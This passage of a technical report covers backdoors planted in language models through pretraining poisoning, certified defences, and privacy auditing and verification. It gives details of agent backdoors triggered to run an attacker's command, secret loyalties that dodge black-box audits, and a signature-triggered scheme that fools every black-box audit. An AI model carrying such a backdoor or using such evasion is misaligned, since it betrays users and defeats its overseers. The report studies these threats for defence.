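
### Backdoors that survive later training

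The further training that developers give a language model after pretraining can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training by teaching models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But these examples taught nearly the opposite of the planted behavior, and a developer unaware of a backdoor may not happen to include examples that counter it.

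Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a clean post-training process that did not target the backdoor. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with poisoned text making up 0.1% of the data. The planted behavior was to run an attacker's command. They then used demonstrations, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer.

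For each test request containing the trigger, the researchers let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's success rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and tests of their general abilities did not reveal a backdoor.

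Poisoning 0.1% of the data would take about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of requests. That rate comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many documents gave only 0.8%, so neither rate is precise. The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behavior measured during pretraining. A harmful action that reliably survives later training may take many more, although success rose with model size, which suggests that larger models could be more vulnerable. All of these document counts are far above the seven or 13 changes at which the standard bound no longer guarantees anything.

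### Tighter certificates for groups

The group privacy formula starts from one published pair of ε and δ. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses the whole privacy profile, a function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The paper computes this profile for a group of k changes at once.

To obtain a certificate, the developer trains many models with DP-SGD and returns the answer that most of them give. Let p₁ be a lower limit on the share of training runs that produce the leading answer, and p₂ an upper limit on the share that produce the runner-up. The leading answer is stable if

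max e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1,

where each maximum is over all values of ε, including negative ones. The first term is a lower limit on the leading answer's share after the changes. The second is a lower limit on the share of runs that do not give the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the leading answer must still be ahead.

Suppose 99% of runs give one answer and 1% give another, and training has ε = 0.059 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for one change to the training data. The group privacy formula then certifies that the majority answer stays the majority after up to 66 changes. Those values of ε and δ fit Gaussian noise in which one change shifts the result by 0.02 standard deviations. Using the full privacy profile of that noise, instead of a single pair of ε and δ, raises the certified number to 116. In the paper's experiments, DP-SGD behaved much like such Gaussian noise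 when the noise was large and the sampling probability small.

The method also distinguishes, for example, 100 additions from a mix of 60 additions and 40 removals. Checking these cases separately gives a stronger certificate, but the developer has to check k + 1 of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the certificates for DP-SGD were better than earlier ones that used Rényi divergences. The paper also corrects a previous certificate of this type, which did not account for k examples being able to push the sum of gradients further than one can.

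The same framework covers voting over shards. If a program picks one of N shard models at random, k changed examples can alter at most k of those models, so the probability of any answer shifts by at most k/N. If the developer also adds random noise to the test image, the certificate covers a small trigger as well, even one that would fool a clean model.

Rose and Oprea train each model on a small random sample of noisy images. They certify larger groups by limiting how much the attacker may alter each image. If 2% of the images are poisoned and each model trains on 50 random draws, about 36% of the samples contain no poisoned image. Without noise, the attacker might control every model trained on the other 64%.

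Now suppose that each poisoned image differs from the original by a distance of at most 0.5 and that the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.5. Rose and Oprea's method calculates the largest effect that one, two, three or more poisoned images could have once this noise is added, then averages these effects over the number of poisoned images a sample might contain. In this invented case, the attacker can shift the vote by at most 29 percentage points, so an answer that wins by 80% to 20% would still win by at least 51% to 49%.

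In their experiments on MNIST images of ones and sevens, more than 45% of test images had a correct and certified answer when an attacker could alter 2% of the training images (about 260 of 13,000) and add a small trigger to the test image. RAB, an older method that adds noise but does not draw samples, certified almost nothing beyond 0.5%. When the attacker could also change labels but could not change the test image, some certificates on the same two digits covered changes to 3.5% of the data.

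These certificates required 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 at 99.9% confidence. Adding noise to the labels helped only when there were two classes. On the full MNIST dataset, the advantage over random sampling alone almost vanished once the attacker could alter each image by a distance of 2. A limit on the size of each change is also of little use for web text, because an attacker who adds a page chooses every word.

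### A vote large enough for 250 documents

The standard voting proof requires a gap of 2 × 250 + 1 = 501 votes for a certificate against 250 added documents. That takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. With 1,000 models, the vote has to be at least 751 to 249.

Doing the same for pretraining would be far more demanding. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model into 501 shards would put about 519 million tokens in each. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original.

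Such an ensemble would probably be much safer than its certificate guarantees, because the proof assumes that a single poisoned document can change a model's vote. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to plant their backdoor in one model and that 250 were enough. If the same held for every shard, an attacker would need between about 25,000 and 63,000 documents to plant the backdoor in 251 of the 501 models. But the smallest model in the study had 600 million parameters, so models with 26 million might be easier or harder to poison.

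### Text that appears many times

Repetition also weakens protection against memorization, as two tests of VaultGemma show. *VaultGemma* describes the first, in which Google's team took about one million samples of training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens edited. They found no matches, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced memorized text at a detectable rate. If the samples were independent, finding none in a million means the true rate is very likely below about three in a million.

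In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for memorization where it was most likely, in 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. They left out passages that merely repeat themselves and those whose opening has more than one continuation. The table shows how often each model completed the passages.

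| Model | Exact match | Less than 10% edited |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, the rate of exact matches rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma's rates are about 30% below those of the two comparable models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama. Some of that difference may not be due to privacy, because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large, larger models generally memorize more, and Llama was trained on different data.

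The two tests are consistent with each other and with the guarantee. Most text in a random sample appears once or a few times, so the guarantee for it is strong, whereas Diwan and colleagues selected text for which the guarantee is weak. But five copies alone would not explain their result. If a passage had been in exactly five training sequences and nothing else had helped the model predict it, the chance of reproducing it would be at most about four in ten million. The standard limit reaches 46% only at 12 sequences.

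The passages that VaultGemma reproduced therefore probably appeared many more than five times in its training data, or other text made them easy to predict. Both explanations are plausible because five was the minimum number of copies in the Pile, VaultGemma's data is much larger, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not count the copies. Some of their passages may not have been in it, so 7.6% is not a memorization rate for that data.

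They also gave the model 200 short prompts asking for contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers contained details that they matched to real people through a web search. They note that this is not calibrated evidence of memorization, since they cannot tell whether those details were in the training data.

### Fewer copies, larger units and better records

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, reduces the number of units that carry the same content. It would complement a guarantee like VaultGemma's, which counts every repeated sequence separately. It works best on exact copies, such as a contact page that appears on many websites. It would not remove mentions of the same secret that several people put in their own words, or 250 different documents written by one attacker.

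Deduplication can also interfere with the guarantee. Suppose a program drops every document that closely resembles one it has already kept. Removing a kept document from the raw data may bring back several documents that the program had dropped because of it, so one change to the raw data causes several changes to the training set. The developer has to account for this or state that the guarantee applies only to the data after deduplication.

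A larger privacy unit can cover differently worded texts from the same source. If the unit is a website, 250 documents on one site count as one change. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, an attacker who controls five sites could raise the backdoor's probability from one in a million to at most 2.2%, however many pages those sites hold.

It is difficult to choose a unit that matches the people who might attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. Treating Wikipedia as one unit would cover that attack, but it would also limit all of Wikipedia to the same maximum influence as a single small blog. Treating each account as a unit would preserve more of Wikipedia's value, but one person can open many accounts, just as an attacker can spread 250 pages over 250 sites. Units often match people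 better when the goal is privacy, because most people do not deliberately divide their writing among false identities.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training. It focuses mainly on secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to covertly advance a particular person's interests. The attacker could be an employee who inserts data without authorization, so deduplicating and filtering the official dataset might not reach the poisoned examples. In Forethought's preferred plan, AI companies would record all training data, audit the finished model and prevent anyone from replacing it with another. They could filter the recorded data before training or use it to guide the audit.

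The proposal is a rough research note that reports no experiments. Its author expects that audits without such records will ultimately be insufficient. Some experimental evidence supports examining the data as well as the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that monitoring the training data identified planted examples even when they were a small share of it, although less precisely as the share fell. They also found that testing the model from outside rarely detected the loyalty. Forethought warns that an attacker might produce data that looks harmless, and suggests extra checks on where data comes from, especially data generated partway through training.

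The bounds on a group's influence all depend on k, the number of examples in the group, and a developer may not know how many examples one contributor supplied without a record of where each came from. With that record, the developer can also find everything from a suspected source and retrain without it on a small scale. Removing the examples together avoids the masking that occurs when copies are scored one at a time, because the remaining copies make up for the one removed. The record does not itself limit what a group of examples can do to a model.

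## Checking that a claimed bound holds

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it trained a model with ε = 2. This claim could be wrong because the mathematics doesn't fit the procedure, as when a developer shuffles the data but reports the ε for Poisson sampling. It could also be wrong because the company described a sound procedure but ran a different one, perhaps with less noise. Ruling out one error does not rule out the other. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* that a cryptographic proof that the stated algorithm ran does not show that the algorithm's privacy guarantee is valid.

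### Errors between the proof and the code

Anyone can use public software to recompute ε from the sampling probability, the noise multiplier and the number of steps. But many mistakes arise later, when programmers turn a correct proof into code. Cebere and colleagues checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the stated guarantees.

One tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random numbers. During the first run, it records each value before and after the program adds noise to it. During the second, it feeds the recorded noisy values back in, so the rest of the program should behave as before. If the program takes a different path, private data has leaked into a part that should not depend on it. If a value differs between the runs by more than the program's assumed limit for one record, the program adds too little noise.

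Some of the errors were small but had large effects. In one library's linear regression code, the noise should have depended on the larger of a feature's two limits, but the code used only the lower one. It would have added no noise for a feature between 0 and 10. Another library removed outliers from the data but then computed its result from the original data. A third ran two noisy calculations on the same column but counted the privacy loss of only one. The tool also flagged Opacus's use of the exact dataset size, a problem someone had reported more than two years earlier.

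The tool found no violations in Google's JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy. A clean result covers only the datasets and program paths in the test, so it cannot prove that a library is correct.

### Testing a training procedure with canaries

A privacy audit is an attack that someone runs on purpose to find a lower limit on how much a training procedure leaks. The auditor creates a canary, an artificial example that should be easy to detect, then trains some models with it and some without it. The auditor next tries to tell the two groups apart, usually by checking whether a model's loss on the canary is below some threshold. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then

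(detection rate − δ) ÷ false-alarm rate ≤ e^ε.

An attack that exceeds this limit proves that the claimed ε is too low.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used such an audit to expose a faulty program. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a privacy guarantee about 30 times stronger than the state of the art. The auditors' canary was a mislabeled picture of a digit with a checkerboard pattern added in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it.

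The loss fell below the threshold for 4,922 models trained with the canary and 174 trained without it. To allow for chance, the auditors replaced these counts with cautious limits of at least 4,491 and at most 274. The calculation is then

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) ÷ 0.00274) ≈ 2.8,

more than ten times the claimed value. The cause was a single misplaced division. The program had already divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, but then divided by the batch size again when it set the noise. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers confirmed the error. According to Tramèr and colleagues, 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

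### Audits from a single training run

Training a large language model 1,000 times for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor includes or excludes each canary by a coin flip, trains the model, and then guesses each flip from the model's behavior. The auditor may decline to guess when unsure.

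With δ = 0, an attacker who starts from even odds guesses correctly with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 88% at ε = 2. The canaries can affect one another because they all train the same model. Steinke and colleagues proved that the attacker is still no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently correct with this probability, apart from a small correction for δ.

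Suppose an auditor guesses on 1,000 canaries and gets 700 right. The conversion has two steps:

1. Allow for luck. An attack with a true success rate of 67.5% would get 700 or more right just under 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 67.5%.
2. Solve e^ε/(e^ε + 1) = 0.675. This gives ε = ln(0.675 ÷ 0.325) = 0.73.

The procedure's true ε is therefore at least 0.73. This is consistent with the claimed ε of 2, but equally consistent with a true ε of 20 and a poor attack. To refute the claim at the same confidence level, the auditor would need about 900 correct guesses.

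This conversion can give a low figure even when the attack is the best possible. If training leaks as much as a single noisy sum with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the best attacker is right about only 60% of the canaries, and a success rate of 60% converts to ε = 0.4. The figure is low because the formula has to hold for the procedure that leaks most at a given ε, and Gaussian noise usually leaks much less than that. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the full trade-off between false alarms and misses, and accounts for auditors answering only where they are most confident. The resulting limits matched the proved values for Gaussian noise, with and without random sampling of the data.

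#### When the auditor can watch training

Results also depend heavily on what the auditor can see. In a white-box audit, the auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step. With such an audit, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower limit of 1.8 on ε for a CIFAR-10 image model with a proved ε of 4. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by keeping more of the evidence. For each canary, the auditor adds up how far every noisy update points in the canary's direction. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two bell curves, and the distance between them gives a limit on ε.

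Three auditing methods were tested on a correct version of DP-SGD and on three versions with deliberate errors. The claimed value was ε = 8 for every version, so an audit detects an error only if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

| Version of DP-SGD | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues (2025) | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
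| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as declared | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the declared sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Only the new method caught all three errors. It models the scores as Gaussian and uses specially chosen gradients as canaries. The auditor inserts these gradients directly, which requires the developer's full cooperation.

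#### When the auditor sees only the finished model

In a black-box audit, the auditor can supply canaries as ordinary training examples but afterwards sees only the model's outputs. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, tested such audits with 1,000 canaries on CIFAR-10, using the same type of image network as Agrawal and colleagues. They compared random images, mislabeled images and two kinds of optimized canaries. Their own kind, IBIS, uses images that are easy to detect and have little effect on one another. The table gives the average lower limit over 15 runs.

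| True ε | Random | Mislabeled | Metagradient (earlier optimized method) | IBIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

At ε = 1, every kind of canary gave a limit near zero. Even at ε = 10, the highest average limit was below 1, so a developer who trained at ε = 10 and claimed ε = 1 would often have passed the audit. The limits also varied so much between runs that the audits could not reliably tell ε = 1 from ε = 4.

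Repeated training gives stronger results but takes much more computing time. Dagréou and colleagues compared two audits of a network trained without differential privacy. One audit used a single training run, and the other trained 1,288 models to test one carefully chosen canary. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the one-run audit detected 31% of its canaries and took 1.3 hours of computing, while the larger audit detected its canary 72% of the time and took 170 hours.

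#### Canaries for language models

A canary for a language model should be unusual enough to leave a trace, but a string of random tokens may be too strange for the model to learn in a small round of fine-tuning. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) use the model to generate canaries in the format of the private data, with its sampling settings adjusted to make unlikely words more common. They fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters on company emails and compared 3,000 inserted canaries with 3,000 held back. They scored each canary by how much fine-tuning raised the model's log-probability for that text.

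Auditors can read these canaries freely because they contain no private data, and can insert several copies of each to measure how protection weakens when a small group shares a secret. Mitchell and colleagues recommend placing canaries in the same training run that produces the released model, because an audit of a separate run would test a different model.

The audit has to be planned before training starts, because an outsider who receives a finished model has no record of which examples the developer randomly left out. The memorization tests on VaultGemma were run without such a record, so they could reveal memorized text but not give a lower bound on ε.

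### Gaps between proved and audited values

If the privacy proof and the code are correct, a procedure's true ε lies between the audited lower limit and the proved upper limit. A wide gap may mean that the attack was weak, that the conversion from guesses to ε lost information, or that the proved limit is loose for real attackers, who rarely see the intermediate models.

Strong audits of ordinary DP-SGD leave little room for the true ε to be much lower than the proved one. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits that came within about 30% of the proved ε under several assumptions about the attacker, including some that used only the final model. Black-box figures near zero, like those from CIFAR-10, are therefore poor evidence that DP-SGD leaks far less than its proof allows.

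Modi and colleagues then changed DP-SGD to filter out unusual examples during training. The filter scores each example using only a differentially private model. As a result, two datasets that differ in one example before filtering still differ in at most one afterwards, and the proved ε stays the same. On a broad set of known audits that use ordinary training examples as canaries, the audited ε fell to about zero with little loss of accuracy.

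Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered procedure is more private than its proof shows, or current audits cannot detect what it leaks. The filter removes outliers, and canaries are usually outliers, so a low audit result could mean only that the filter removes canaries. They tried to address this by designing canaries to get past the filter, and these also showed less leakage than with plain DP-SGD. But a better attack could still raise the audited figure. A regulator can therefore reject a claim of ε = 2 if the audited figure is above 2, but cannot rely on a low figure to accept a claim of ε = 0.1 for a procedure with a proved ε of 2.

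### How a dishonest trainer can pass every black-box audit

Better attacks will not solve the problem if the trainer is determined to cheat. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that a trainer can pass every feasible black-box audit and still provide no differential privacy. Their proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already relies on.

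A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The owner of the signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can forge a signature in any realistic amount of time.

Suppose an auditor can send datasets to a training service and inspect the models it returns. The dishonest service works as follows:

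1. It reserves a small part of each dataset for a message and a signature.
2. When a dataset arrives, it checks whether the signature is valid.
3. If the signature is valid, it trains without any privacy protection. If not, it runs ordinary DP-SGD.

An auditor without the signing key will almost never submit a valid signature, so every test returns the result of honest DP-SGD. A test that could tell the dishonest service from an honest one would have to contain a valid signature. The auditor would then have found a way to forge signatures, which contradicts the assumption that they are secure.

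Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including those with valid signatures. Changing the few entries that hold the signature switches the service between private and non-private training, which completely changes its results. The service therefore can't satisfy differential privacy for any useful value of ε.

A similar trick works on a finished model behind a website. The operator trains the model privately but adds a program that checks each question for a valid signature. If the program finds one, it returns the training data; otherwise, the model answers normally. Users without the key cannot detect this, however many questions they ask.

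The theorem concerns deliberate deception, so audits remain useful for finding honest mistakes like the misplaced division. It also applies only to auditors who cannot see inside the system. Someone reading the code would notice the signature check but would still need evidence that the same code produced the model and runs when users query it.

### Proving that the procedure ran

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the data, which hides the data and prevents the trainer from changing it later. The trainer then provides a proof of training, which *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines as a proof that the final parameters came from running the declared procedure on the committed data.

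For DP-SGD, the proof has to cover the random choice of each batch, every gradient, the clipping and the noise. It must also show that the trainer drew the noise at random instead of picking convenient values. Checking each update means repeating its calculation inside the proof, which is very slow. Bell and colleagues report that Confidential-DPproof (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) took about 100 hours on MNIST for a logistic regression, a simple classifier that used features from an existing network.

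#### Checking an answer instead of every step

Bell and colleagues reduced this to about three hours on a laptop for a model that sorts inputs into two classes. Their scheme applies to convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl, so any local low point is as low as the loss gets. Finding the bottom can take many passes over the data, but checking a proposed answer takes only one, to confirm that the gradients there nearly cancel out.

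The training procedure works in rounds. The first round uses half the examples, the second uses a quarter, and so on. In each round, the trainer minimizes the loss plus a penalty for moving away from the previous answer, then adds Gaussian noise to the result. The penalty limits how far any one example can shift the minimum, so the noise can hide that shift. With 60,000 examples there are 16 rounds, and the verifier has to check only 60,000 gradients and 16 sets of noise values, not how the trainer found each minimum.

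The accuracy guarantee is close to the best possible for private convex training. But training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this shortcut does not extend to language models. The current program also produces proofs that only a verifier who takes part can check, although the underlying protocol allows a version that anyone could check.

#### Monitoring with trusted hardware

Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for neural networks of useful size. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) put the overhead at more than 1,000 times the training time in some cases, even with only 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving one day of training would take almost three years.

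Their alternative uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read or tamper with. The hardware can also certify to an outsider which program is running inside. The newest AI chips have this protection built in, but many older ones do not. Running all of training inside a protected area of the main processor would make it eight to nine times slower for the language models they tested and about 20 times slower for an image model.

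Ge and colleagues therefore use ordinary graphics processors to compute, clip and sum the gradients, and use the protected area as a monitor. The monitor controls the random numbers, adds the noise, updates the model and checks the gradient sums by recomputing some of them. For language models, this takes only 4.4–14.9% longer than standard DP-SGD.

Random checks catch frequent cheating but may miss a rare case. If the monitor rechecked one step in ten, it would miss a single forged step 90% of the time, but if 50 steps were forged, it would miss all of them only 0.5% of the time. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the monitor has to tolerate small mismatches. A dishonest trainer could hide small changes within that tolerance, so the system keeps a running total and limits how far these changes can add up.

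The evidence on rare forgeries is experimental. Ge and colleagues simulated trainers who forged gradients to pull the model toward a more accurate, non-private version. When the trainers forged fewer than 50 steps (less than 1% of training in the language-model tests), they gained little accuracy, and attacks detected no additional leakage. A trainer who only wants a better model would therefore have little reason to forge so few steps. But a trainer who wants to leak one particular record might need only a single forged step, because a forged sum could depend on that record far more than clipping allows.

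| Method | Tested on | Time | What an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression on MNIST features | About 100 hours | The cryptography and its implementation |
| Bell and colleagues | Two-class logistic regression at MNIST scale | About 3 hours | The cryptography and its implementation |
| Ge and colleagues | Language models, in runs of roughly 5,600 to 15,000 steps | 4.4–14.9% more than standard DP-SGD | The chip maker, the monitoring program, and experiments on rare cheating |

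For comparison, VaultGemma has a billion parameters and was trained for 100,000 steps. Trusted hardware looks like the more realistic way to verify a run of that size, though it gives weaker assurance than a full cryptographic proof.

#### What a proof of training leaves open

None of the three methods checks the privacy mathematics, so the reported ε could still be wrong. They also start from the data as the trainer submits it, so they can show that the program clipped every sequence, but not that each person's writing appears in only one sequence. They also don't show that earlier training, such as the pretraining of a feature extractor, was private.

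The outsider also needs to know that the verified model is the one answering users' questions. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes how to link proofs across the whole process. A company would commit to the training data, prove that this data produced the model, and attach to each answer a proof that it came from that model. This would close the loophole of the website that secretly checks for signatures. Researchers had built some of the parts separately, but Balan and colleagues knew of no complete system.

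### What a voting certificate needs

Anyone can easily check the mathematics of a voting certificate by computing the certified radius from the vote counts, but the facts behind those counts are harder to confirm.

The developer has to fix the number of shards and the rule for assigning examples to them before training, and should publish a commitment to both. An auditor with access to the data can then recompute every assignment. The developer should also fix the training settings in advance, because if it chose them using the whole dataset, one changed example might alter the settings and therefore every model.

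The auditor also needs evidence that each model was trained only on its own shard. If the developer has fixed the random seeds, the auditor can retrain a sample of the models and compare them with the originals. This works only if training is exactly repeatable, which may require the same hardware and software.

A few badly trained models would weaken the certificate but not make it useless. Suppose b of the models were in fact trained on the whole dataset. One changed example might then alter all b of their votes, plus the vote of one correctly trained model. After k changes, at most k + b votes can differ, so the certified radius falls by b.

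The ensemble of 500 tool-calling models had a median certified radius of 249. If an auditor retrained 50 of those models at random and every one matched the original, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at most 27 of the 500 were wrong, so the median request would still have a radius of at least 222.

Finally, the reported vote counts have to be accurate. A provider could report 620 votes to 240 when the count was 440 to 420. An auditor with copies of the models can rerun them on disputed questions. Users without that access could rely on Balan and colleagues' proofs of individual answers, but each model in the ensemble would need its own proof for every vote.

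### What an attribution report needs

To recompute attribution scores, an auditor needs the training data, the final weights, and the exact code and settings. Methods that track training also need saved checkpoints, the data order, the learning rates and the optimizer state. The auditor can then repeat the calculation and retrain the model without a few chosen documents to check whether the scores predicted the change in its behavior.

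The auditor should choose the questions and documents for these tests after the developer has committed to the data and the model. Otherwise, the developer could report only the questions on which no document scored highly. The data record must also be complete, because a document missing from it gets no score. A proof of training could rule out such omissions, but currently only for small models or with trusted hardware.

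Even a perfect repetition would confirm only that the developer calculated the scores correctly, not that they limit influence. Checking an attribution report also requires much more disclosure than checking the other two kinds of claim. A proof of DP-SGD can keep the data secret, and an auditor checking a vote needs to see only the shards they sample after the assignments are settled. An auditor checking an attribution report may need the entire training set, including the private records that the developer wanted to protect.

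## What the guarantees cost in capability and computation

Differential privacy is the only guarantee that a developer has applied throughout the pretraining of a billion-parameter language model, so researchers know more about its drawbacks than about those of other guarantees. It makes the model less capable and increases the computation needed for training.

### Scaling laws for private training

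A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it, which in ordinary training are mainly the model's size and the amount of text. McKenna and colleagues added ε and the number of people who contribute data to these inputs.

The researchers trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences, with either no noise or one of 18 noise levels. They measured how loss depends on model size, number of steps and noise, then used a privacy accountant to calculate how much noise each combination of ε, dataset size and batch size would need. Training a separate model for every combination would have taken far too much computation. This method assumes that a larger batch helps mainly by reducing the effect of the noise, so the results may somewhat understate the benefit of large batches.

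The amount of noise in the averaged gradient depends on σ/B, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch halves this ratio as long as σ stays the same. But a larger batch makes each example more likely to take part in a given step, so σ eventually has to rise to keep the same guarantee. For large batches, the required σ is roughly proportional to B√T/(Nε), where T is the number of steps and N the number of contributors. The ratio σ/B is then roughly proportional to √T/(Nε), which doesn't depend on the batch size. Beyond that point, the developer can reduce the noise only by finding more contributors, accepting a larger ε or training for fewer steps.

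This is why extra computation eventually stops reducing the loss. With 100 million contributors and ε = 1, the loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. In ordinary training, the loss does not level off at this scale.

The best private models are also much smaller. With a budget of 10²² operations, the best size is about 10⁸ parameters with differential privacy and about 10¹⁰ without it. A training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a smaller model leaves more of the budget for large batches. McKenna and colleagues found that for ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, rather than the standard 20.

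Even a very weak guarantee makes training less efficient. An ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against attackers who guess whether an example was in the training data, although researchers have found even larger values effective against attempts to reconstruct the data. Yet at ε = 1,000, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio for training without noise. Much of the avoidable computation comes from using settings suited to ordinary training. In one comparison, a well-chosen private configuration matched the best of three standard ones while using a fifth of the computation.

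McKenna and colleagues estimate that a developer could train a billion-parameter model well with data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. That is enough computation to process roughly 17 trillion tokens, so training would use each person's 512-token sequence about 33 times. For training without privacy guarantees, they cite an estimate that two billion examples would suffice for a 20-billion-parameter model. If the privacy unit is a person, a developer scaling up private training this way would soon run out of people, since there are only about eight billion.

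VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence, which made far more units available. Its settings imply that training processed about 53 trillion tokens and took about 3 × 10²³ operations. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. Proving to an outsider that the run was private would have required additional computation.

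The developers refined the scaling law before this run, and *VaultGemma* reports that the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the law, first fitted to small BERT models, also applies to models that generate text.

### VaultGemma's benchmark scores

The table shows four of the benchmarks on which Google compared VaultGemma with two ordinary models. All scores are percentages.

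| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | Easy school science, multiple choice | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a text | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | Questions about social situations, multiple choice | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge, no answers to choose from | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

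VaultGemma performs about as well overall as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. VaultGemma's developers estimate that it trails current models trained without privacy guarantees by roughly five years of progress. The largest relative loss is on TriviaQA, where it answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly as Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 3 1B also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole difference between the two models.

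Google released *VaultGemma* in September 2025 and called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Nobody appears to have published a larger one since. In the June 2026 conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale.

Gemma 3 1B was small even when it was new, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. The table therefore understates how much capability a developer would give up by choosing the best privately pretrained model over the best available one. That gap can no longer be described as a few points on these benchmarks.

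### Why rare facts suffer most

VaultGemma's weakness at trivia follows partly from the guarantee itself. Suppose only one training sequence gives the year a village opened its first school, and a model trained without that sequence would guess the year correctly 1% of the time. At ε = 2, training on the sequence can raise this to at most 7.4%. DP-SGD treats all sequences alike, so the bound that limits how often the model reveals a stranger's phone number also limits how often it recalls this harmless date.

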